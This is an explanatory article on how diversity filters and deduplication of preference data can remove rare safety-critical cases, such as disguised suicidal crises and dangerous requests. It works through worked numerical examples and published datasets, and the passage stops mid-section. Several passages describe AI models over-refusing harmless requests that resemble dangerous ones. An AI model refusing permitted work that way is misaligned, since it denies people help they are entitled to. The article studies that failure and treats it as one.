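# How diversity filtering of preference data affects rare, safety-critical cases

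## Preference data, diversity filters and rare high-stakes cases

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person, or another AI model, judged to be better. Developers train language models on them at a late stage, when a model can already write fluently and follow instructions. They use this training to shape how the model handles requests that have no single correct answer, including how frank to be, when to refuse, and what to do if a user seems to be in trouble. The collections are large and repetitive, so developers may first thin them out by dropping examples that resemble others or by picking a varied subset. A few of the examples concern suicidal users or requests for dangerous help. Researchers have seldom directly studied whether thinning removes too many of these, and whether that makes the trained model worse. Most of the evidence comes from image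 datasets and from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without comparing them.

### Preference pairs

Suppose a user has told a chatbot, over several messages, that they no longer sleep and that their family would manage better without them. The user then asks how to move the registration of their dog's microchip into their sister's name. One candidate answer lists the steps for changing the registration. The other asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, gives a crisis line number, and offers to help with the registration too. An annotator marks the second answer as better. The conversation so far (the prompt), the two answers and the annotator's mark make up one preference pair. This example is invented, but OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the pattern it follows, in which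 a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress.

The annotator can be a model. In the training work behind Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Claude, the company's model, wrote two answers to each of a set of invented scenarios about relationships, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as still central to this stage of training. Anthropic's post on how Claude handles talk of suicide and self-harm also lists human preference data among the things that define an appropriate answer.

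There are two common ways to learn from such pairs. The older one uses a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the probability that an annotator prefers answer B to answer A depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers B is 50%. If B scores 2 higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate scoring network. It trains one copy of the language model and keeps another frozen. An answer's score is how much more likely the trained copy is to produce it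 than the frozen copy, measured on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by a constant. The same formula converts these scores into preference probabilities.

Both methods normally give every pair the same weight in the average, so the pair about the microchip counts as much as a pair about the tone of a thank-you note. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly do affect training more than pairs it already ranks correctly, which helps rare cases a little. But the formula doesn't account for how much harm a wrong ranking could do.

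### What a diversity filter measures

To compare texts by meaning, a developer first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts judged similar lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows that the two lists represent in space. The score measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Two examples count as near-duplicates if their score exceeds a threshold the developer sets, say 0.95.

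Before measuring similarity between preference pairs, a developer has to choose whether to embed the prompt alone, the prompt with the better answer, or the whole pair. If the developer embeds only the prompt, two pairs with the same question get a similarity of exactly 1, even when their answers are quite different.

Clustering sorts embeddings into groups. The standard method, k-means, places a fixed number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each example to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its examples. It repeats the assigning and moving steps until little changes. A developer can then take some examples from each group, or look for near-duplicates only within groups, which requires far fewer comparisons. Here, a diversity filter means any step that drops examples because they resemble others or picks examples because they differ.

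Developers filter preference data mostly for practical reasons. Training on fewer pairs costs less, and filtering before annotation also saves the cost of human judgements. A model probably learns little from the fortieth pair about rewording a polite email that it didn't learn from the first ten. Training on thousands of nearly identical prompts can also make a model overfit, learning habits that suit common requests at the expense of everything else. Meta removed near-duplicate dialogues from the post-training data of its Llama 3 models, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how common the practice is for preference data. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that developers mostly explain how they use the data in fine-tuning but omit details of how they select prompts and filter.

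### Frequency and severity

A rare safety-critical case is a situation that makes up a very small part of the data but where a bad answer could cause serious harm. Rarity and stakes vary independently: a question about sharpening a scythe is rare but low-stakes, and high-stakes questions need not be especially rare. Roughly 6% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled in March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. More than a quarter of those were about health and wellness, and the high-stakes questions among the guidance conversations included ones about medication doses and infant care.

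A diversity filter normally has no information about how common or how severe a hazard is. The distances it uses reflect how common a way of writing is, and the same hazard can appear in many kinds of writing. One suicidal user writes a poem, another asks about a dog's microchip, and a third asks how many tablets come in a packet. Each text lies among harmless texts of its own kind, and the distances don't show that the three are related. Conversely, a hundred crisis prompts that annotators wrote from one template lie close together and look like a very common request. Severity depends on what happens to a person after the conversation, which comparing texts cannot measure. A developer can supply the missing information by labelling the hazards in a separate step before filtering.

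The disguised cases deserve particular attention because models still handle them less well than obvious ones. In an August 2026 evaluation, the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 AI model variants. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide, where the wording may be very close to that of ordinary fiction.

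### How rare such conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The rates per message are the better guide to preference data, because each pair starts from one point in a conversation. A collection of 100,000 pairs that mirrored ChatGPT traffic exactly would contain about 50 pairs on suicide and 10 on psychosis or mania.

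OpenAI acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain, because with events this rare, small changes in the detection method change the estimate a lot. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts are true cases, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on both true cases and harmless texts. It finds 99 of the true cases but also flags 999 harmless texts, so about ten out of eleven flags are false. False positives create the same difficulty for anyone counting rare cases in a preference dataset before and after filtering.

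More recently, Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 had markers of severe vulnerability, which covers acute crises and imminent danger. In 0.076%, the conversation had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. A conversation can contain many messages, and severe vulnerability is broader than suicidal intent, so the higher rate does not show that crises became more common after October. The researchers also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the figures don't measure dangerous requests.

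Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is many people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users in September 2026. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, the same share as a year earlier, that would be about 1.5 million people.

All of this describes what people type into a product, and the mix in preference data may be quite different. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on the company's human-feedback platforms in eleven months. Anthropic later had a model search them for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757, and all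 but 62 of the rest came from red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. These numbers don't give a rate, because one transcript may hold many exchanges, and not every exchange yields a preference pair. Still, dangerous requests of this kind seem to get into feedback data almost only when somebody puts them there on purpose, which would make their number depend more on a developer's decisions than on what users do.

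Test sets also contain few of these cases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 queries about suicidal ideation (0.39%) and 36 about self-harm (0.19%) in the health benchmarks it examined, and only 9 of the 73 came from benchmarks built around conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a safety study of a mental health chatbot, notes that small and uniform prompt sets are poor at detecting "low-frequency but clinically consequential failures". A filter could therefore make a model much worse at handling these cases while barely changing its score on an ordinary benchmark.

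### Counting what a filter removes

The count of a category is the number of its examples in a dataset, and its share is that number divided by the size of the dataset. The retention rate is the fraction of the category's examples that survives a filter. Suppose a pool of N pairs in which rare cases have the share s. The filter keeps a fraction r_rare of them and a fraction r_common of everything else. It leaves N × s × r_rare rare pairs and N × (1 − s) × r_common others. Dividing the rare pairs by the total makes N cancel:

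new share = s × r_rare / (s × r_rare + (1 − s) × r_common)

When rare cases make up a very small share s of the data, their share after filtering is close to s × r_rare / r_common, where r_rare and r_common are the retention rates for rare and common cases. The new share therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a filter that removes 90% of the rare cases and 90% of the common ones leaves it unchanged.

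Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 100 (0.1%) concern one rare hazard, and cuts the pool to 50,000. The natural baseline for comparison is a random subset of the same size.

| Subset of 50,000 pairs | Rare pairs left | r_rare | r_common | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline, on average | 50 | 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10% |
| Filter that loses rare cases | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04% |
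| Filter that favours rare cases | 80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The count and share of rare pairs can move in opposite directions. In the last row, the share rises by more than half even though 20 rare pairs were removed. The share determines how much of the training signal concerns the hazard, and the count limits how many different versions of the hazard the model is trained on.

The number of rare pairs kept also varies by chance. About 95% of random halves of this pool contain between 40 and 60 of them, so a filter that leaves 45 is consistent with chance, but 20 is clearly too few for chance to explain. With only 10 rare pairs in the pool, the estimate above for psychosis and mania, a random half would usually contain 2 to 8, and even a badly biased filter would be hard to detect from a single hazard.

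Any diversity filter then raises two questions. Does it leave fewer rare safety-critical cases than a random subset of the same size would? And does a model trained on the filtered data behave worse on such cases than a model trained on the random subset? The answers can differ. Twenty well-chosen pairs may train a model as well as fifty repetitive ones. A filter that keeps fifty pairs might still do harm if it keeps only cases where the intent is stated openly and removes those where it is disguised.

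The effect of filtering also depends on whether the labels on the remaining pairs are correct. When clinicians rated answers to sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A model would be better off without a rare pair whose label favors the worse answer. And if labels are noisy, a model needs more pairs to learn the right lesson, so losing thirty of fifty could hurt more than it would with accurate labels.

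Performance on the rare category has to be scored separately. If good answers on a hazard that makes up 0.1% of prompts fell from 95% to 50%, the average over all prompts would drop by only 0.045 percentage points. Scores can also differ between single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations on the same subjects. The company also counts refusals of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, because a model that refused everything near the topic would do well on the dangerous prompts but fail people with harmless questions.

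## How deduplication changes the number of rare cases

Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated examples, can raise or lower the share of rare cases in a dataset, depending on whether the rare cases resemble one another more than the rest of the data do. In the earlier pool of 100,000 preference pairs, 100 concern one rare hazard. Suppose those 100 are all unlike each other, and deduplication removes half of the other 99,900 pairs as near-copies. That leaves 100 rare pairs and 49,950 others, which doubles the rare share to about 0.2%. A random subset of the same size would hold about 50 rare pairs.

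Suppose annotators wrote the 100 rare pairs from a template, so deduplication keeps only 20% of them but 95% of everything else. The count falls to 20 and the share to 20 / 94,925, or 0.021%. A random subset of that size would hold about 95 rare pairs. The pool has shrunk by only 5%, so a developer who checks only the total would have no reason to suspect that four-fifths of the rare pairs are gone.

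The effect of deduplication on the number of rare cases depends on how the filter decides that two examples are the same and on how repetitive the safety data are.

### Exact copies and shared openings

The simplest deduplication method is exact matching. A program converts each example into a short code, called a hash, and drops any example whose hash has already appeared. Identical texts always get the same hash. The program usually standardizes the text first. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, this step ignores differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation.

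The developer has to choose which text to hash. CuratorKIT, an open-source library that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built for preparing training data, hashes the prompt together with both answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, likewise describes removing a preference pair only if its conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer all match those of another pair. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes matching on the prompt text alone. The data pool in that paper included HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the safety pairs that Ji, Hong and colleagues released in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024).

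The choice matters a lot when a dataset has several pairs for each prompt. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists the number of prompts and pairs in ten public preference datasets, and the last column below is calculated from those numbers.

| Dataset | Pairs | Prompts | Left at one pair per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | 115,092 | 99.7% |
| UltraInteract (reasoning) | 161,927 | 76,086 | 47.0% |
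| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K (safety) | 26,874 | 6,975 | 26.0% |
| UltraFeedback (general) | 340,025 | 63,591 | 18.7% |
| All ten datasets | 848,965 | 335,160 | 39.5% |

If a developer pooled all ten datasets and kept one pair per prompt, the safety dataset's share would fall from 3.2% to 2.1%, assuming that no prompt appears in two datasets. HH-RLHF's share would rise from 14% to 34%. This wouldn't help with dangerous requests, because *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) labels the same 115,396 pairs as the helpful part of HH-RLHF, without the red-team part. UltraFeedback would lose even more than the safety data, so safety data isn't the only kind with many answers to one prompt.

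Matching on the whole pair removes far fewer examples, but it can still distort the data when several annotators judge the same answers. *BeaverTails* (2023), another safety preference dataset, by Ji, Liu and colleagues, averaged 3.34 annotations for each question and answer, and its annotators agreed about which answer was less harmful only 61% of the time. Suppose three annotators compare the same two answers and split two to one. The data then contain two identical pairs and a third with the answers reversed. Exact matching deletes one of the identical pairs, which turns the majority into a tie.

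OpenAI used a looser rule for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company looked for prompts that shared a long opening, removed the repeats, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. Comparing openings is a reasonable way to find repeats if customers paste the same instructions before every request, but it misses important differences that come later in the prompt. For example, if an app puts the same 300 words of instructions before every user's message, a message in which somebody says goodbye to their family would look like a repeat of one about homework.

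Capping the number of prompts per user could also reduce the number of rare cases. InstructGPT's prompts came from people trying out a product, few of whom presumably sent hundreds of dangerous requests. But dangerous requests in feedback data can come mostly from red teaming, as they did at Anthropic. If a few red teamers had each written 1,000 dangerous prompts, a cap of 200 would remove 80% of those prompts but very few ordinary requests.

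### Overlapping text

To find texts that are nearly the same, a program can cut each one into short overlapping sequences and compare the two sets. The usual measure is the number of sequences the texts share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of sequences in the two texts. J is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Calculating J for every pair of texts in a large dataset would take far too long, so it is estimated with MinHash, which *SEDD* (2025) describes as a standard way to find approximate duplicates. MinHash assigns a pseudo-random number to every sequence and records the lowest number in each text. The probability that two texts have the same lowest number is J. Repeating this with 100 different ways of assigning numbers gives each text a signature of 100 lowest numbers, and the fraction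 of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J.

Comparing every pair of signatures takes too long when there are millions, so the program splits each signature into bands, for instance 20 bands of 5 numbers, and compares two texts only if they agree on at least one whole band. The probability that two texts with similarity J agree on at least one band is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is 99.96% when J is 0.8, 47% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.3.

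The method counts every sequence equally, whether or not it changes what a good answer would be. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot: "My daughter is four and about an hour ago she swallowed a small round coin from the kitchen drawer. She is playing and seems fine. Can it wait until the morning?" Another parent might send the same message with "battery" in place of "coin". A coin often passes without harm, but a button battery can burn through a child's gullet within hours, so the right answer is to go to hospital at once.

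By default, CuratorKIT uses sequences of three characters and treats texts as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.85. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the two messages share 126 of 140 sequences, so J is 0.90. A filter that used these settings and compared only prompts would delete one of them. The problem is worse for long templates, because one different word changes a smaller share of the sequences. Comparing the answers as well would help, because a good answer about the battery has little in common with a good answer about the coin.

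Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided MinHash in *Fine-T2I* because many of their prompts, which a language model had written for an image generator, had similar sentence structures but differed in important details. MinHash also tends to miss paraphrases, which may be useful here. If two people describe the same danger in different words, their messages share little exact wording, so the filter keeps both. It is therefore fairly unlikely to remove messages that disguise a crisis, unless whoever wrote them used a template.

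MinHash is often only the first stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to find candidate duplicates in pretraining text, then checking them with a stricter measure based on how many edits would turn one text into the other. The developers accepted some wrong deletions in exchange for speed, which is easy to defend with billions of web pages. The edit check wouldn't save the message about the battery, though, because replacing one word is a very small edit.

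### Semantic deduplication

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings, so it can also find texts that say the same thing in different words. The best-known version comes from Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, who developed it mainly on images. It has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every example with a model that someone has already trained.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means.
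3. Within each cluster, calculate the cosine similarity of every two examples, and treat those above a threshold as duplicates.
4. Keep one example from each group of duplicates and delete the others.

For a set of 440 million images, comparing every image with every other would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Sorting the images into 50,000 clusters and comparing only those in the same cluster reduces this to about 4.6 × 10¹². However, if two near-copies fall in different clusters, they are never compared, so both stay in the set.

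Abbas and colleagues embedded the images and ignored their captions, which resembles embedding a prompt and ignoring its answers. Their method left 72% of the images at a similarity threshold of 0.97, about half at 0.88, and only 20% at 0.74. As the threshold falls, the method goes from deleting copies of the same picture with a different crop or color filter to deleting different pictures of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. Deleting one of two copies of a conversation does little harm, but conversations with two suicidal users who describe their situation in similar words are more like the two retriever pictures, because they are separate cases.

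Published similarity thresholds vary widely. *RMGAP* used 0.70, CuratorKIT's documentation shows 0.92, and an example in NVIDIA's documentation for its data-preparation software is equivalent to 0.99. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because embedding models spread texts out differently. But the 0.8 that Ma and colleagues chose for image prompts and the 0.9 in *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open language model, are based on the same embedding model. At 0.8, only 5.6 million of 44.8 million image prompts remained.

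A fixed threshold can treat a similarity of 0.951 differently from one of 0.949. *CuraWeb* (2026) argues that this deletes too much near the boundary, and replaces the cutoff with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. This kept many more technical documents in a dataset of billions of web pages. A similar rule might help keep rare preference pairs, but it wouldn't help where embeddings miss a decisive difference.

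### Which copy survives

The fourth step, choosing which example to keep, can matter as much as the threshold. SemDeDup keeps the example least similar to the center of its cluster, which favors unusual members of a group. That might be a good choice for safety data, since a disguised request may well be the least typical example, but garbled text may be too. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version for video that keeps the highest-resolution copy and removes about 30% of the data. FairDeDup, a later variant of SemDeDup for images, changes which examples it keeps to protect under-represented groups.

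Meta's rule for Llama 3, from 2024, is the clearest documented case of deduplication in the post-training of a major language model. Meta embedded and clustered whole dialogues. Within each cluster, it sorted them by quality score multiplied by difficulty score, then worked down the list, keeping a dialogue only if its similarity to every dialogue already kept was below a threshold. Meta describes this rule as one of several cleaning steps, mainly for supervised fine-tuning data. For preference data, it describes a different step, which drops a pair if annotators found its two answers too close in quality but does not address repeated prompts.

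Embedding whole dialogues helps preserve disguised cases, because a filter that compared only last messages would treat the conversation about the dog's microchip as a copy of any other question about microchips. But a single alarming sentence may hardly change the embedding of a long dialogue.

The order of the list also affects how many rare cases remain. Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.95 and three prompts ask for increasingly dangerous versions of the same thing. The mild and moderate versions have a similarity of 0.96, as do the moderate and severe ones, but the mild and severe versions have a similarity of only 0.91. If the moderate version has the highest score, the filter keeps it and deletes the other two. If the mild version has the highest score, the filter deletes the moderate one and keeps the severe one. So whether the most dangerous prompt stays in the data can depend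 on which of the two milder prompts scored higher.

To make *PKU-SafeRLHF* more diverse, Ji and colleagues asked a language model to write three prompts at a time, ranging from minor to severe harm. But prompts written together from the same instructions may well be similar. The dataset labels 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity, so a developer could at least count how many severe cases a filter had deleted.

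### What recent open models do

Reports on open models describe filtering in somewhat more detail than Chalkidis found among the largest developers, and their filtering of preference pairs is mostly mild. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses exact matching. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing most DPO prompts at random from the fine-tuning data and adding one other source of safety-related instructions. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of more than 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety, with the writing prompts also drawn from the fine-tuning data.

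A random draw from the fine-tuning data leaves the share of rare cases unchanged on average, but it also carries over the effects of earlier filters. Developers have documented stronger deduplication at that earlier stage, as with Meta's rule for Llama 3. In *LLM360 K2*, a filter with a threshold of 0.9 removed 19,391 entries from what appears to be safety data for fine-tuning. If such a filter deletes the only prompts about some hazard, nobody will write preference pairs for them later, and the hazard will be missing from the preference data even though the developer never filtered the pairs. A separate source of safety prompts, as in LLM-jp-4, limits the damage if it covers the missing hazard.

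### How repetitive safety data are

Safety data is likely to contain more repetition than ordinary data. Real dangerous requests are hard to collect, so developers write them or have a model write them. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, two language models produced 78% of the prompts. The larger model worked from example prompts and written rules for each kind of harm, and prompts that follow the same examples are likely to share wording and structure. Developers also tend to reuse one another's work. The prompts in *BeaverTails* came largely from red-teaming data that Anthropic had already published.

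There may also be fewer distinct subjects. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) used k-means to sort the red-team prompts in HH-RLHF into ten groups, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy and racist language. This is weak evidence, because the researcher chooses how many groups k-means produces. The paper also found that the prompts varied widely in seriousness. Anthropic had given its crowdworkers no definition of harm, and while some asked about violent crimes, one asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

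Datasets also differ in how many answer pairs they have per prompt. *BeaverTails* has 361,903 preference pairs but only 16,851 different prompts, or about 21 pairs per prompt. The full *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset has 166,800 pairs for 44,600 prompts, fewer than four each. To vary the answers to each prompt, its developers generated ten extra answers with more randomness and selected ones that were well written and unlike each other. Refusals might be harder to vary. In the safety pairs in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the chosen answers are refusals that the model itself wrote under a standing instruction to refuse. These refusals could be almost interchangeable, so any filter that included them in its embeddings would rate the pairs as more similar than their prompts are.

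Published near-duplicate rates for *PKU-SafeRLHF* and HH-RLHF are hard to find, and the number of pairs per prompt can't replace them because different prompts can be nearly identical. The best measurements come from other kinds of safety data. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that only about 11% of prompts in the safety test AdvBench had no near-duplicate in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large set of math problems. For HarmBench, another safety test, it was 84%. When building STAR-1, a safety dataset for supervised fine-tuning, its developers reduced 529,816 prompts to 40,961.

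Safety data can be extremely repetitive, but HarmBench shows that they don't have to be. How many rare cases survive deduplication probably depends more on how the developer obtained them than on whether they concern safety. Prompts that a few people or one model produced to fill a category are likely to behave like the 100 templated pairs, of which 20 survive. Conversations that real users started in a crisis are likely to be closer to the 100 unique pairs. Deduplicating a dataset that contains both would increase the share of natural cases and reduce the share of manufactured ones. That might be an improvement for crises, but it could be a serious loss for requests about weapons, where nearly all the examples are manufactured.

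### Reasons to remove copies

There is a strong case for deduplication, partly because repetition in ordinary data crowds out rare cases. *CuraWeb* describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of web pages in which up to 99.96% were duplicates, and argues that such repetition leaves a model less room to learn rare technical knowledge. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) reports dense clusters of near-identical text, such as automatically generated advertisements for Nike shoes, that remained after deduplication with MinHash.

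Models are more likely to memorize examples they see many times. This is a particular concern for conversations with people in distress, because a model might repeat their private details to someone else. *SEDD* points out that test results look better than they should if copies of the same example end up in both the training data and the test data.

The results for images are encouraging on average. Abbas and colleagues removed 37% of the images in their main dataset with no loss of accuracy on a standard test, and 50% with a loss of less than half a percentage point. Random deletion reduced accuracy much more. With 37% removed, results improved on about 20 of 30 tasks and became substantially worse on only about three. But averages like these can hide a loss on a rare category, and the models tested match images to captions and had not been trained on preferences.

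The rules that keep test data out of training data also delete examples for resembling others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes removing any pair that shares a run of 13 words or word pieces with a prompt in one of its benchmarks. If the message about the coin were in a benchmark, this rule would remove the battery pair, because the two messages share the 14 words before the word that differs and the 16 after it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* sets a milder rule, which removes a document only if it contains at least 30% of a test example's 13-word runs. Counting in words, the battery message contains 6 of the coin message's 19 runs, or 32%, so it would still be removed. Developers can't trust their tests without such rules. But if safety benchmarks and safety training data come from the same red-team prompts, the rules may remove the training pairs that most resemble the tested hazards.

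### What repeated examples contribute

Ten exact copies of a pair have the same weight in training as one pair counted ten times. If deduplication reduces 100 templated pairs to 20, the hazard's share of the training signal falls from 0.1% to 0.021%. If the deleted pairs were copies, this lower share is the only loss, and a developer can restore it to 0.1% by counting each of the 20 remaining pairs about 4.75 times.

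InstructGPT provides some evidence that developers can reweight preference data without deleting any of it. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. OpenAI then processed all the pairs from each prompt together and averaged over them, so a prompt with 36 pairs had no more weight than a prompt with 6. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model got better at predicting preferences it hadn't trained on. A developer worried about having 21 pairs per prompt could therefore keep them all and reduce their weight. Near-duplicate prompts would still count separately, unless the developer also treated each group of them as one prompt.

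Repeating examples isn't always harmful. Tirumala and colleagues trained a model on two passes over 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, which they had selected by removing semantic duplicates and the most typical documents. It predicted a set of instructions and answers better than a model trained on one pass over 40 billion randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on two passes over 20 billion random tokens did worst. These results come from initial training, where data are far more plentiful than rare preference pairs, but they suggest that the choice of examples to repeat matters more than whether any are repeated.

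Near-copies can also protect against a bad example. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the answers that annotators had marked as less harmful in HH-RLHF, and judged only 11.8% of them acceptable. In most of the others, the model either failed to give a sensible answer or said something harmful that was still better than the alternative. If a filter keeps one of five near-duplicate pairs at random, its preferred answer has about a 12% chance of being acceptable. If all five stay and their quality is independent, the chance that at least one preferred answer is acceptable is 47%. Using a quality score to choose which pair to keep would do better than either, but only if the score is reliable.

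Weighting the remaining examples cannot make up for removing a variant that differs in an important detail. A model that trains on both the coin and the battery has to learn that the answer depends on the object. If only the battery pair remains, the model may learn to send every child who has swallowed something to hospital, which is mildly over-cautious. It may instead learn that a child who seems fine can wait until the morning if only the coin pair remains, and that advice could be fatal for a child who has swallowed a battery.

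A developer can't tell which kind of loss has occurred from the number of pairs that remain. Suppose the 100 templated pairs form 20 groups of five, and the filter keeps one from each group. If the five pairs in each group are the same request with different names and greetings, the remaining 20 cover everything the 100 did. If they involve different objects, such as a coin, a battery, a magnet, a grape and a tablet, then 80 different situations have been lost. The retention rate is 20% either way, so a developer would have to read some of the deleted pairs alongside the ones kept from the same groups.

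## When a similarity score misses the difference that matters

Embeddings capture topic and wording much better than they capture danger, so comparing them can repeat the mistake that MinHash makes with the coin and the battery, even though an embedding represents a text's meaning and not just its strings of characters. Whether a request is dangerous can depend on one word, on the user's intent, or on something the user said earlier, and changing any of these may barely move the embedding.

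*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces part of the problem to how embedding models learn. They represent words by the contexts they appear in, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. For example, a doctor can tell a patient to start or stop a drug without changing another word. As a result, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity.

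### Dangerous prompts and their harmless lookalikes

*Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) measured the similarity that embedding models assign to dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that look like them. If a filter treats such a pair as near-duplicates, it keeps only one. A model may then learn to comply too readily if the filter drops the dangerous prompt, or to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous (over-refusal) if it drops the harmless one.

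The first test used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, with 25 prompts of each of ten types. XSTest already had dangerous counterparts for 200 of them, and the researchers wrote counterparts for the other 50. For the second test, they took 939 dangerous prompts from the Do-Not-Answer dataset and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to make each one safe in five ways, changing only a small part each time. They used the safe version most similar to the original.

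They compared 11 embedding models, which spread texts out very differently. To correct for this, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, split them at random into two halves, and averaged the similarity of all 250,000 pairs across the halves. This random average was 0.092 for a model called SBERT-all and 0.721 for one called ST5-Base. They then rescaled every score:

normalized similarity = (cosine similarity − random average) / (1 − random average)

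A score of 0 means two prompts are no more alike than a random pair, and 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. The table shows the XSTest results, averaged over the 11 models.

| Type | What makes one prompt dangerous and the other harmless | Average normalized similarity |
|---|---|---|
| History | Inviting a biased opinion, or asking for a fact | 0.637 |
| Context | Real life, or a safe setting such as a video game | 0.592 |
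| Discrimination (group) | A real group of people, or a nonsensical one | 0.531 |
| Definitions | Misusing a dangerous word, or asking what it means | 0.520 |
| Privacy (fiction) | A private person, or a fictional character | 0.503 |
| Target | Whom or what the action affects | 0.486 |
| Homonyms | The dangerous or the safe sense of a word | 0.419 |
| Privacy (public) | A private person, or a public body | 0.386 |
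| Discrimination (action) | Real discrimination, or a nonsensical kind | 0.371 |
| Figurative language | A literal meaning, or a figure of speech | 0.359 |

The models did best when a word changes meaning, as "kill" does between killing a person and killing time. They did much worse when the request stays the same and only its setting changes. For example, most of them gave a high similarity score to a question about stealing a car and the same question set in the game *GTA 4*. This is worrying for disguised crises, because a suicide plan in a story and a real one may also differ mainly in their setting.

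Some models handled context better than others. On those prompts, LLM2vec-Mistral, which is built from a large language model, scored 0.429 and SBERT-all scored 0.653. Good results on general embedding tests did not reliably predict how well a model handled context. LLM2vec-Llama3 had the best general results of any model trained on public data, but it scored 0.546.

A diversity filter may be especially likely to remove the harmless prompts that would do most to prevent over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared how three language models represent prompts internally. It found that harmless prompts of the kind models wrongly refuse were closer to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts were. This evidence is indirect because a filter normally uses a separate embedding model.

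Kim and colleagues also tested whether dangerous prompts of the same kind lie close together. For each prompt in Do-Not-Answer, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbors belonged to the same one of 12 types of harm. The counts were high for leaks of personal information and for stereotypes, and low for disinformation and hate speech. A filter is more likely to merge separate cases in the first two types, such as a request for a colleague's email address and a request for a colleague's phone number. Disinformation prompts are scattered, so deduplication is less likely to remove them, but a developer who searches for them by similarity will also miss more of them.

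### What the threshold means under different models

Normalized scores are useful for comparing models, but a filter applies its threshold to the raw cosine similarity. Rearranging the formula converts one into the other:

cosine similarity = random average + normalized similarity × (1 − random average)

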